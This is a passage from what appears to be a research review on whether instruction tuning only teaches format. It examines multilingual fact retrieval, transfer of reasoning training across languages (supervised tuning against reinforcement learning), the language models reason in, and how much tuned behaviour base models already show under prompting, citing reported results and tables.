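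Small models therefore have trouble using a fact across languages even when they are given an article that contains it, whether because they misread the article or word the answer badly. This is a minor problem for the best models, so their remaining errors must come mostly from failing to store or retrieve facts.

### Learning how to retrieve facts

Models also fail to retrieve facts they have learned when only one language is involved, and this case is easier to study. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small base model, on invented countries and their capitals. In the first stage, one copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other also saw the same facts as questions, commands, lines of dialogue and entries like "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies learned new capitals only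 from statements.

Both copies could then complete the statement about a new country more than 99% of the time. But when the request was a list item, "- Capital of X:", the copy that had seen only statements never succeeded, while the other copy succeeded in 97.7% of cases. Neither had seen a list item in training. Practice with several forms of request had thus taught the second copy how to retrieve facts it learned only later.

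What the model learned from practice depended little on which facts it practiced on or whether they were right. It still retrieved 63.9% of the new facts from list items after practice on wrong capitals, and 90.0% after practice on currencies. The researchers also located the failure in the model's internal state just before the answer. When they replaced that state with the one from a successful request, the copy trained on statements retrieved 96.3% of the facts instead of none, so the facts were already in its weights.

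This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis in an important respect, as Jang and colleagues partly acknowledge. Instruction tuning shows a model many forms of request, which could make pretrained facts available without adding new ones. But it also means that format matters more than style, because the format a model was trained on can determine whether it answers correctly or not at all.

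All the forms of request were in English, so the experiment does not show that practice in English helps a model retrieve facts in Persian. Two results give some reason to doubt that it does. Two English forms that shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with the practice material improved only to 16.5% and 22.7%, and a Persian request would share even less. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, models practised Chinese questions about half of the invented places but still could not answer in Chinese about the other half. Practice with the form of a question was apparently not enough when the model had learned the fact under an English name.

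### Does any of this contradict the hypothesis?

None of these experiments shows ordinary instruction tuning adding facts that the base model didn't already have in any language. The researchers who trained models on made-up places and capitals added knowledge on purpose, as Raghavendra and colleagues did with news. A fact that a model learned in English but can't produce in Persian still came from pretraining. Gao and colleagues found that instruction tuning left conductivity almost unchanged, which is what one would expect if tuning mainly teaches format.

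The results count against the idea in *Lens* that languages already share most of their knowledge after pretraining. That idea is an addition to the hypothesis, and it seems roughly right for common facts in large models but wrong for rare facts, especially across scripts. The pretraining-limit prediction also needs to change, because what a model can say about a subject in Persian depends on how often the subject came up in Persian text, and only partly on what the model read in English. That may be why Chirkova and Nikoulina's raters found more factual errors outside English.

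Tuning on spelling variants is the hardest case to classify because it makes a model correctly answer questions it previously got wrong. The published gains are modest, so the tuning may only elicit an existing ability by Li and Liu's criterion.

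## Does reasoning trained in one language work in another?

Training a model to reason in one language usually makes it more accurate in other languages too, if it can understand questions in them. Most of the evidence comes from maths problems. Training on a thousand English examples of long reasoning can raise accuracy even in Swahili and Telugu, although the model then reasons in English. On school maths, requiring the model to reason in the user's language lowers accuracy slightly in French or German but much more in Swahili.

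Reasoning is a harder test of the superficial alignment hypothesis than chat, because a maths problem has one correct answer and a single wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. The hypothesis also looked weakest on reasoning in the English experiments.

Tuning on English examples might improve an ability that does not depend on language, in which case the examples should help in every language the model understands, whichever language it reasons in. It might instead teach only a style, the habit of writing out steps, which was all the GPT-OSS models seemed to need in the Arabic reading tests. That should also help in every language, but a few examples should be enough, and the untuned model should already solve many of the problems given several attempts. Or the skill might be tied to the language of the steps, so that a model trained on English solutions loses most of its improvement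 when it has to reason in Thai.

### Adding one language to English maths examples

Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *English is Not All You Need*, tuned five base models on 22 mixtures of languages for each of two tasks, for a total of 220 runs. Three were Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and two were Google's Gemma-3 models, with 1 and 4 billion. For the maths task, the training data had 10,000 problems with worked solutions per language, and the test was MGSM. The other task was API calling, in which the model turns a user's request into a command for another program. It had about 3,000 training examples per language and 399 test requests, which required commands absent from training. An answer counted as correct only if the command and all its details were exactly right.

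The mixtures contained one to ten languages. The examples in each language were translations of the same set, so adding a language never added new problems. The test languages for every model were English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which was in none of the mixtures. The table shows the median gain over tuning on English alone, in percentage points, when one language was added to the English examples.

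| Language of the test | Gain in maths | Gain in API calls | Comparisons in which two languages beat English alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 8.4 | 9.3 | 87.5% |
| Other languages, not in the tuning data | 1.6 | 3.4 | 74.4% |
| English | 3.4 | 0.9 | 75.0% |

Training on solutions in one language, such as Bengali, helped mostly in that language. The Bengali set contained the same maths as the English one, so the model must have gained from practice in reading Bengali problems or writing Bengali solutions. This suggests that the skill is partly tied to language, though the smaller gains in other languages show that some of it transfers.

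With more tuning languages, scores in high-resource languages levelled off, while scores in low-resource languages kept rising. The one clear exception was the smallest Qwen-3 model, whose scores on API calls began to fall slightly after four or five languages. In Spanish and Japanese, the largest model of each family did at least as well after tuning on six or nine other languages as after tuning on English and the test language. In Bengali and Swahili, tuning on nine other languages matched direct training in 62.5% of comparisons and never beat it.

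No mixture included Telugu, so it is the purest test of transfer, but there is also no Telugu-tuned model to compare with. Dhaliwal and colleagues conclude that a varied tuning set cannot fully replace examples in a low-resource language that differs greatly from the others.

Each added language also added 10,000 maths examples, so the ten-language set was ten times as large as the English one. The researchers argue that this isolates variety, because the problems stayed the same and every run could train for up to six passes, with the best checkpoint chosen on separate validation examples. But a model that meets each problem in ten languages also takes ten times as many training steps per pass. A regression over all the results has the same difficulty. It estimates the contribution of the number of tuning languages $L$ to accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

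$$0.053\,\sqrt{L/10}$$

Tuning on ten languages instead of one therefore adds about 3.6 percentage points, while including the test language in the tuning set adds 8.9. The 3.6-point gain may come partly from more data, since adding languages also adds examples. In chat, Kew and colleagues found that adding languages helped even when the number of non-English examples stayed fixed.

### Why would Spanish solutions help in English?

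The 3.4-point gain in English is hard to explain if tuning teaches only format. That is eight or nine more correct answers on a test of 250 problems. The English-only models had already seen 10,000 English solutions, and in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, 100 were nearly enough to remove formatting errors. Adding Spanish or Swahili translations can hardly have taught a model more about how to lay out an English solution.

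Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that a model that goes over the same English problems several times may start to memorise their wording and lose some of the ability it brought from pretraining. Translations would make memorising less useful, so the gain in English might come from avoiding this loss rather than from learning a new ability. Adding English paraphrases of the same problems, in the same number as the translations, would help to test this. If paraphrases helped as much as translations, the cause would be volume or varied wording rather than anything specific to other languages. Dhaliwal and colleagues did not make that comparison.

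### Rewarding correct answers instead of copying solutions

Supervised tuning trains a model to reproduce solutions that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on solutions it writes itself. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, compared the two on a Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion weights, using maths problems they had machine-translated from English. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training made those with a correct final answer more probable. The reward did not depend on the language of the solution. They trained separate copies in seven languages and tested each copy on MGSM in ten languages. The base model averaged 31.8%.

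| Training language | Average after supervised tuning | Average after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.2 | 62.7 |
| Chinese | 46.9 | 66.0 |
| Spanish | 47.6 | 69.4 |
| Russian | 46.7 | 69.5 |
| French | 47.0 | 70.7 |
| Japanese | 47.6 | 70.9 |
| German | 46.3 | 71.5 |

To compare languages with different starting points, the researchers also calculated how much of the possible improvement each model achieved. For a set of languages $\mathcal{L}$ and accuracies in per cent, their generalisation score is

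$$\frac{100}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{\text{tuned accuracy}_l - \text{base accuracy}_l}{100 - \text{base accuracy}_l}$$

A model trained with reinforcement learning on German problems averaged 60.4 across the ten languages, while one trained to copy German solutions averaged 19.3. In Thai, for example, the reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 17.6% to 75.3%, or 70% of the possible gain.

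Reinforcement learning on German problems raised Bengali accuracy from 1.2% to 63.3%. German problems can't teach a model Bengali, so the base model must have understood Bengali maths far better than its score suggested. The same training raised Swahili accuracy only from 7.3% to 15.9%, and no other training language did better. This contrast fits the pretraining-limit prediction if the base model had learned a fair amount of Bengali and very little Swahili.

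On MMath500, a harder set of problems in six languages, the researchers also counted how many problems each model solved at least once in six attempts. The base model was right in 30.9% of single attempts but solved 61.2% of the problems within six. Reinforcement learning on German raised single-attempt accuracy to 61.4%. By Li and Liu's criterion, much of that gain was elicitation, because the base model could already reach the answers in a few attempts. But the trained model solved 78.2% of the problems within six attempts, so it could also reach some answers that the base model did not find in six.

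After training on English, the copy trained with reinforcement learning had a higher average on MMath500, mainly because it did better in Chinese and in Japanese (54.2% against 18.1%). The copy trained on solutions scored 5.1 points higher in German, and the two scored about the same in French and Spanish. The researchers repeated the comparison on MGSM with another base model, SmolLM3-3B, and again found a large advantage for reinforcement learning and a smaller one for training on non-English data.

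### Why did German problems work better than English ones?

Huang and colleagues noticed that the copies trained on German or Chinese had stopped reasoning in those languages. None of the German-trained copy's solutions to German questions were in German. When given a German question from MMath500 about how much a maths club earned from selling cakes, it answered correctly, but in English with a few German nouns left in, as in "Calculate the revenue from Kekse". The English-trained copy answered 96.2% of German questions in German and 89.0% of Chinese questions in Chinese.

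The researchers then tried to keep the German-trained copy writing its solutions in German. An instruction in the prompt had no effect on German questions. When half of the reward depended on using the language of the question, 99.9% of the solutions to German questions were in German, but average accuracy over the six languages fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. For the Chinese-trained copy, the instruction alone kept nearly all solutions to Chinese questions in Chinese, and average accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.7%.

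Huang and colleagues suggest that German's complex grammar may encourage more general reasoning. This seems unlikely, because all six non-English languages worked better than English. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on German problems gets more rewards when it switches to English, where it reasons best, and then does the same with Thai and Bengali problems. A model trained on English problems never has to switch. Switching doesn't explain everything, since the German-trained copy also did better on the English version of MGSM, at 91.0% against 85.8%.

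They offer two further explanations for the success of reinforcement learning. One is that the model learns from solutions it wrote itself. To test this, they used supervised tuning on correct solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Average MGSM accuracy rose to 66.8%, against 46.3% for tuning on the translated solutions and 71.5% for reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning can evidently produce strong transfer, so the translated solutions were probably a large part of the problem. The other explanation is that training on German changed the model's internal states less than training on English did.

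### A thousand English reasoning traces

Both experiments used thousands of problems. Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether a thousand would be enough. They studied the s1 models, which other researchers had made by tuning Qwen2.5 on 1,000 English problems, mostly in maths and science. Each problem came with a long reasoning trace (the working that a model writes before its answer) from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives MGSM accuracy for the model with 14 billion weights. After tuning, this model could use up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

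| Language | Before tuning on traces | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| French | 67.6 | 85.2 |
| Japanese | 70.4 | 83.6 |
| Chinese | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| Bengali | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Telugu | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Swahili | 40.4 | 55.6 |
| Average of all eleven languages | 70.9 | 80.9 |

Accuracy rose in every language, including the four low-resource ones. The thousand English traces contain no Telugu, so this is good evidence for the transfer prediction. It is weaker evidence for the small-data prediction, because Qwen2.5's developers had already instruction-tuned the model and the traces only added long reasoning. Training on much more English and Chinese data seems to have done harm. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 800,000 traces in those two languages, scored 22.4% in both Swahili and Telugu. Yong and colleagues suspect that it had lost much of its earlier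 knowledge of Swahili and Telugu.

The improvement depended on model size and subject. Raising the reasoning limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens added 9.4 points outside English for the model with 14 billion weights, but at most 1.8 for one with 1.5 billion. On a translated version of MMLU, longer reasoning added 11.5 points in science and maths but only 3.2 in business, and it eventually lowered the score in medicine. Medical accuracy fell below that of the original Qwen model, by up to nearly 10 points, even in English. What the model learned from the traces therefore transferred more easily from English to Bengali than from physics to medicine.

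Tuning on the thousand traces also changed the language the model reasoned in. The original Qwen model answered in the language of the question, even when the prompt contained eight worked examples in English. After tuning, it reasoned mostly in English, and at least 92.5% of the sentences in its reasoning had no foreign words. In the rest, it usually quoted a phrase from the question and discussed it in English. For example, given a Japanese problem about the fibre needed for a robe, it quoted the Japanese phrase for half the amount of white fibre, worked out in English that this meant half the amount of blue fibre, and added two and one.

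English traces don't always help. He, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning*, tuned Qwen3-4B on the same thousand problems, translated into several languages. Qwen3-4B is a newer model that already reasons at length in the language of the question. Pairing the translated questions with English traces lowered its average on MGSM from 74.0% to 65.3%, perhaps because it trained the model out of reasoning in the question's language, which already worked. Traces in the language of the question raised the average to 76.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from Swahili, which rose from 29.0% to 47.2%, while Thai and Japanese fell by three or four points.

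### Making the model reason in the user's language

Users can check a model's reasoning only if they can read it. Yong and colleagues made the s1 models reason in the language of the question by writing the instruction and the first words of the models' reasoning in that language. In this experiment, the high-resource languages were English, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, and the low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

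| Model size | High-resource, reasoning in English | High-resource, in the question's language | Low-resource, reasoning in English | Low-resource, in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.9 | 84.5 | 53.6 | 44.4 |
| 14B | 90.3 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| 32B | 91.2 | 90.5 | 80.8 | 73.4 |

The original 14-billion-weight Qwen model, which also reasoned in the language of the question, scored 67.6% in French. After tuning on English traces, it scored 88.4% when it reasoned in English and 88.0% when it reasoned in French, so almost all of the improvement carried over to French reasoning. In Swahili, its score rose from 40.4% to 59.6% with English reasoning but only to 44.4% with Swahili reasoning, which lost about four-fifths of the gain. Reasoning trained in English therefore seems to carry over fully only to languages the model knows well. Reasoning in Swahili also took roughly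 3.5 times as much computing as reasoning in French for the same problems.

On harder problems, the loss of accuracy can be large even with a capable model. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled models in eleven languages. When asked to think in a given language, the 32-billion-parameter model did so for 46.3% of competition maths questions. Writing the opening words of its reasoning in that language raised the share to 97.9% but lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 17.0%. Accuracy also fell on graduate-level science questions, from 40.3% to 33.4%, but rose slightly on the easier MGSM problems. Much stronger models now exist, so the size of the loss may have changed.

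Whether the model reasoned in a language depended on more than how well it knew that language. On the competition questions, it reasoned in Russian almost every time it was supposed to, but when the question and the request were both in French, it used English about 97% of the time. When asked in Japanese to think in Japanese, it mostly used Chinese. It can hardly have known French that much worse than Russian, so this looks like a habit learned from its training traces, which is closer to format than to ability. Qi and colleagues found that tuning a smaller model on 100 examples per language made it reason in the requested language more often, but it still lost accuracy.

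Other work emphasizes ability more. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), models follow instructions about which language to use much more reliably in the final answer than in the reasoning before it, so they lack the capacity to sustain a long argument, especially in low-resource languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) also reports that models drift back to English when they have to reason in Japanese.

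Even extensive training in the user's language may not close the gap. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned two models on about 50,000 Korean questions. The reasoning was in English, in Korean, or in English with important terms left in Korean. They tested the models on translated competition maths and on Korean language and culture.

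| Language of the reasoning | Maths, Gemma-3-4B | Maths, Kanana-1.5-8B | Korean culture, Gemma-3-4B | Korean culture, Kanana-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1 | 60.5 | 50.3 | 66.2 |
| Korean | 25.6 | 31.8 | 40.6 | 67.2 |
| Mixed | 55.8 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 74.6 |

In maths, models that reasoned in Korean scored only about half as high as those using English. On Korean culture, Kanana, a Korean company's model, did slightly better when it reasoned in Korean, but both models did best with mixed reasoning. Son and colleagues argue that English reasoning suffers from mistranslated questions and Korean reasoning from weaker logic. However, another model wrote all the reasoning traces, and its Korean reasoning may simply have been worse.

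### Reading the problem or working it out

A wrong answer to a Swahili problem can come from misunderstanding the question or from reasoning badly in Swahili. Yong and colleagues varied the two languages separately for the 14-billion-weight s1 model:

| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| Swahili | 59.6 | 44.4 |

Switching only the reasoning from English to Swahili lowered the model's score by 10 points, while switching only the question lowered it by 35. The model's main difficulty was evidently reading Swahili, which it could not learn from a thousand English traces.

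Lim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?*, found the same without any tuning. Qwen2.5-7B solved 16.0% of MGSM problems when both the question and the working were in Swahili, and 63.1% when the question was machine-translated into English but the working stayed in Swahili. Both figures exclude replies in the wrong language. For Chinese, translating the question added only 2.4 points. Adding a short English outline of the problem's structure to the original Swahili question raised accuracy to 22.9%, though few such gains in individual languages were statistically significant.

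### Tuning on translated questions without answers

If reading is the weak point, training a model on questions alone should help. *Question Translation Training for Better Multilingual Reasoning* (2024) proposes tuning a model first to translate maths questions into English and then to solve English problems. Models trained this way gave the same answer in different languages more often than models trained only on English solutions. They also did about as well on the original question as on a translation, so they no longer needed to translate it first. A follow-up, *The Power of Question Translation Training in Multilingual Reasoning* (2024), reports benefits whether the model reasons in words, writes a program or answers immediately.

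In *Getting More from Less*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) kept only the translation stage, so the model never saw an answer during tuning. In one experiment, they trained Mistral-7B with LoRA to translate 10,000 product reviews from a single language into English. They then put a few worked examples in the prompt and asked whether reviews in 20 languages were positive or negative, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

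| Test language | Before tuning | After translating from Chinese | After translating from Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.2 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 84.0 | 72.0 |
| Swahili | 58.0 | 75.8 | 81.2 |
| Bengali | 71.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Hindi | 81.6 | 88.8 | 64.4 |
| Thai | 83.0 | 88.4 | 51.4 |

Practice translating Chinese raised accuracy in Icelandic by 21 points and in Swahili by 18. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the model must have used what it learned of those languages in pretraining. That is a fair reading, but the score also rose by 6 points in English, where the reviews need no translation. The model may therefore have benefited from seeing thousands of reviews like those in the test, even without their labels. The task is also much simpler than a maths problem, so the results provide little evidence about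 reasoning in several steps.

Tuning the model to translate from Swahili lowered accuracy in some languages instead. Thai fell from 83.0% almost to chance, and Hindi and Bengali lost 17 points each. Training on 10,000 Swahili reviews and their English translations is very unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of Thai, so a low score after tuning does not prove that the base model lacked the ability.

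*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) also uses no labeled answers, but it trains on reasoning directly, using reinforcement learning to reward a model for reaching the same answer in different languages. Accuracy on MGSM rose substantially, most in the languages where the model was weaker, with smaller gains on other tests. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so a model that was consistently wrong would earn it too. The method can therefore work only if matching answers are usually correct, which requires that the model can already solve many of the problems.

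## Is the tuned behaviour already present in the base model?

Much of the tuned behaviour is already present in the base model, at least in languages the model knows well. An untuned Llama 2 translates almost as well as a tuned one if someone supplies the first two tokens of the answer. With three example exchanges in the prompt, other base models become fairly good assistants in Spanish, French and Basque. Tuned versions still usually give better answers, and very small models need tuning more.

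If instruction tuning only selects a format, a good prompt should be able to select it too. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so a base model that responds well to a prompt could already do so before tuning, unless it copied the response from the prompt. A bad response is weaker evidence, because the prompt may have been poor. Marchisio and colleagues had already used prompting to keep a base model responding in the user's language, but giving good answers is a harder test.

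### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 with Meta's chat version of it, in English. They gave the chat model 1,000 prompts and recorded its replies. They then went through each reply one token at a time. At position $t$, they gave the base model the prompt $q$ and the chat model's reply so far,

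$$x_t = (q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

and looked up where the chat model's next token, $o_t$, came in the base model's ranking of possible next tokens. A position counts as shifted if $o_t$ ranks fourth or lower.

The chat model's token was also the base model's most likely token in 77.7% of positions, and among its three most likely in 92.2%. In one reply, the two models' predictions matched on the answer, "Chihuahua", and on most of the facts about the dog's weight and length. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which open a sentence, a list or a refusal. Most shifts came early in the reply. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results.

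This test overstates how similar the base model is to the chat model, because the base model always continues text written by the chat model and never has to continue from its own mistakes. If the two models agreed on each token independently 77.7% of the time, the base model would reproduce the first twenty tokens of a reply in only 0.6% of cases. Lin and colleagues note that base models often repeat the question or invent further ones, and a single early token can cause this.

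The percentages also give every token equal weight. Most tokens, such as the last piece of a long word, are easy to predict, and any competent model will predict the same ones. In the pastry problem that Chen and colleagues describe, the right and wrong totals differ by only a few digits. A low share of shifted tokens is therefore good evidence that tuning mostly changes style, but weak evidence that the remaining changes don't matter.

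If a base model lacks only the style, a prompt might supply it. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, puts the same instructions and three example exchanges before every question. The example answers acknowledge the question, give some background, list the main points and end with a summary. In English, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat versions that their developers had tuned, according to the paper.

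### Two tokens of Ukrainian

In *Prefix Text as a Yarn*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea across languages, mostly on translation. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a copy they had tuned on the Alpaca instructions using LoRA.

The base model usually did not translate when simply asked to. The researchers tested it with 500 sentences, four language pairs and ten ways of asking for a translation. On average, it produced a translation, good or bad, in 31.8% of cases. The rate was 21.6% from English to Ukrainian and 39.6% from Chinese to Portuguese.

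They then measured how often the tuned model's next token was among the base model's $K$ most probable ones:

$$\text{agreement}_K = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}\left[\,y_l \in \text{top}_K(x_l)\,\right]$$

$L$ is the number of examples, $x_l$ is the text given to both models, $y_l$ is the token the tuned model chooses, and $\text{top}_K(x_l)$ contains the base model's $K$ most probable tokens. The bracket is 1 if $y_l$ is in that set and 0 otherwise. If the tuned model's token is in the base model's top 20 for 90 of 100 examples, $\text{agreement}_{20}$ is 90%.

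The researchers first gave both models only the instruction and compared the first token of their translations. They then added the tuned model's first token to both inputs and compared the second token, and agreement rose sharply. When the models' top choices still differed, the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top 20 tokens in 90.8% of cases.

One of Zhan and colleagues' examples asks for a Ukrainian translation of a quotation that begins "We now have 4-month-old mice". Given such a request, the base model often continues in English. If someone adds the first two tokens of a Ukrainian translation, the prompt contains an English sentence, a request to translate it and the beginning of a Ukrainian sentence, so the most probable continuation is the rest of the translation. Here the first token is probably just a quotation mark, and the second might be the Ukrainian word for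 "now". They used two tokens because the first is sometimes only punctuation or a number, which doesn't indicate the language.

The table gives their spBLEU scores. For the "label" column, they replaced the request with the source sentence followed by a label such as "Ukrainian Translation:". The opening tokens came either from the tuned model or from a translation model with 600 million weights.

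| Translation | Request alone | Label | Opening tokens from tuned model | Opening tokens from translation model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 7.7 | 5.9 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 0.2 | 11.0 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| Chinese to English | 12.0 | 24.3 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Ukrainian to English | 9.3 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 34.6 | 34.4 |
| German to French | 1.0 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 29.8 |
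| French to German | 3.2 | 15.4 | 23.0 | 22.9 | 24.1 |
| Chinese to Portuguese | 0.9 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Portuguese to Chinese | 7.3 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 11.3 |

When given two tokens from the tuned model, the base model never scored more than 1.6 points below it. With this help, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model scored slightly higher on average than Mistral's own tuned version.

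Llama 2 might have seen these test sentences in pretraining, so the researchers repeated the experiment with translations published after its release. The base model with opening tokens scored 24.7 BLEU into Chinese, 12.1 into Ukrainian and 1.3 into Hebrew, compared with 25.9, 12.8 and 2.3 for the tuned model. Using opening tokens from the translation model raised the base model's Hebrew score only to 2.3. Consistent with the pretraining-limit prediction, neither better opening tokens nor English tuning could make up for the Hebrew that Llama 2 had not learned.

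### What the opening tokens give away

Much of the benefit of a head start seems to come from revealing the target language. With the label alone, the base model matched the tuned model when translating into English but fell behind in the other six directions. It could evidently translate without a head start but lacked a strong enough signal to write in Ukrainian or German. Kew and colleagues suggested that a little multilingual tuning teaches a similar mapping from input to output language.

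The tokens reveal more than the language, though. When Zhan and colleagues started English-to-Chinese translations with random Chinese tokens, the score fell from 7.7 to 6.2. A random modal verb raised it only to 8.0. But a random word also starts the sentence wrongly, which would spoil a translation even if the model had correctly switched to Chinese.

A fairer test used a dictionary translation of a single word from the sentence. This gave the model the target language and one relevant word, but often the wrong beginning for the translation. With this help, the English-to-Ukrainian score rose from 0.2 to 18.1 and the German-to-French score from 1.0 to 18.3, but the Portuguese-to-Chinese score fell from 7.3 to 5.0.

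Another experiment separates the format from the answer more cleanly. The models had to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, and the researchers gave the base model the tuned model's first label. That label was right in at most 18.3% of cases. Yet the base model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 37.9 to 50.0 in French, from 33.2 to 45.3 in Portuguese and from 33.8 to 44.1 in Russian. Since the labels were mostly wrong, they must have helped by showing the model the format of the answer. But in Chinese and Arabic, the scores fell slightly.

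The 90.8% figure is weaker evidence than the translation scores because the top 20 is a lenient standard. The twentieth-ranked token can have a probability of at most 5%, and often has far less. If a good translation needed the right choice from 20 candidates at five positions, there would be 3.2 million combinations, and the base model might almost never produce the right one even though every token in it was in the top 20. The translation scores don't have this problem because the base model generates every token after the first two.

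The formal version of the hypothesis that Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed in 2026 points to another difficulty. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so two of them contain only

$$2\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 30 \text{ bits}$$

By their measure, that would be a very short program. But each sentence needs different opening tokens, so a program for the whole task would have to include a way to produce them, such as a dictionary or a translation model. Only the language names in the label change, so although the label brings out less of the ability, it is better evidence that the ability needs only a short program.

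Translation also differs from chat because the prompt already contains everything the answer should convey. The researchers also tested summarising an article in another language, with one worked example in the prompt. The base model scored 7.6 for overlap with reference summaries and the tuned model scored 7.4. Starting the base model's answer with tokens from the tuned model lowered its score to 6.7. All the scores are so low that their similarity means little.

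### Example conversations instead of tuning

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) tested open-ended chat in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*. They translated URIAL's three examples into Spanish, French and Basque, and gave base models the examples in the same language as the prompt. They compared the answers with those from the same models given only the instruction, and with those from the developers' tuned versions. The main base models were Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B. EuroLLM's pretraining data was about half English and about 6% each French and Spanish. For Basque, they used a version of Llama 3.1 that Sainz and colleagues had adapted to the language.

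GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts in each language, scoring helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement from 1 to 5. The table gives the average of the five grades. The last column gives the share of the gap between the base model and the tuned model that the examples closed. This share is $(e-z)/(s-z)$, where $z$ is the base model's score with the instruction alone, $e$ is its score with examples and $s$ is the score after tuning.

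| Model | Language | Instruction alone | Three examples | Tuned | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Spanish | 3.25 | 3.79 | 4.47 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French | 3.10 | 3.75 | 4.45 | 48% |
| EuroLLM 9B | English | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 96% |
| EuroLLM 9B | Spanish | 3.13 | 4.09 | 4.46 | 72% |
| EuroLLM 9B | French | 3.06 | 4.12 | 4.43 | 77% |
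| Basque Llama 3.1 8B | Basque | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 32% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | English | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 80% |

Ponce and Etchegoyhen conclude that examples are less effective outside English. In EuroLLM, the tuned model's lead grew from 0.02 points in English to 0.37 in Spanish and 0.31 in French, but in Llama 3.1 it was slightly smaller in Spanish and French than in English. They also give 4.27 as the English average with examples, but that is EuroLLM's score alone, and the two models average 4.06. The drop from English to the other two languages is therefore smaller than they suggest.

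The results depended more on the model family than on the language. One likely reason, which the researchers also suggest, is that Meta trained its Llama models on people's preferences between answers, while EuroLLM's developers used only instruction tuning. EuroLLM is therefore the better test of what instruction tuning adds, and the examples closed at least 72% of the gap between its base and tuned models in every language.

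The examples brought the base model closer to the tuned model on some qualities than on others. In Basque, it scored 4.89 for replying in the right language, compared with 4.93 after tuning, and its style was also close to the tuned model's. Its answers were less thorough, scoring 3.55 for depth compared with 4.44. Depth scores may partly reward length, so some of this gap could be a difference in format.

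The base models also needed little prompting to refuse unsafe requests. In English, Llama 3.1 and EuroLLM averaged about 2.0 out of 5 for safety with the instruction alone and 4.9 with the examples, only one of which was about safety. In Spanish, Llama 3.1 scored only 3.69 with three examples but 4.85 with twelve. A failure with three examples can therefore be due to the prompt rather than the base model.

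More examples also improved the ordinary answers. With twelve examples, the EuroLLM base model scored 0.06 points higher than its tuned version in English and came within 0.12 points of it in Spanish. With six, it came within 0.06 points in French. At best, the Llama 3.1 base model remained 0.37 points behind its tuned version in Spanish and 0.65 behind in French. Using 24 examples made several results worse, probably because they filled EuroLLM's limited context.

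The one-billion-parameter Llama is the hardest model to reconcile with the idea that tuning only selects a format. Even with examples in its prompt, the base model scored 1.5 points below its tuned version and failed to stop writing in 13.4% of its answers. No prompt the researchers tried closed most of the score gap. Tuning may have taught the small model something new, but small models are also worse at learning from examples in a prompt, so the base model may already have had abilities that the examples failed to bring out.

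### Shared and separate representations

Looking at a model's internal states can show whether tuning builds a connection between languages or uses one that already exists. *Lens* separates what languages share at a given layer from what distinguishes them. For each language, it averages the model's internal states at the last token of several hundred texts. The averages form the columns of a matrix $M$, which the method splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

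$$M \approx M_a\mathbf{1}^\top + M_s\Gamma^\top$$

The vector $M_a$ is the same for every language. $M_s$ contains the directions in which the languages differ, and $\Gamma$ gives each language's position along them.

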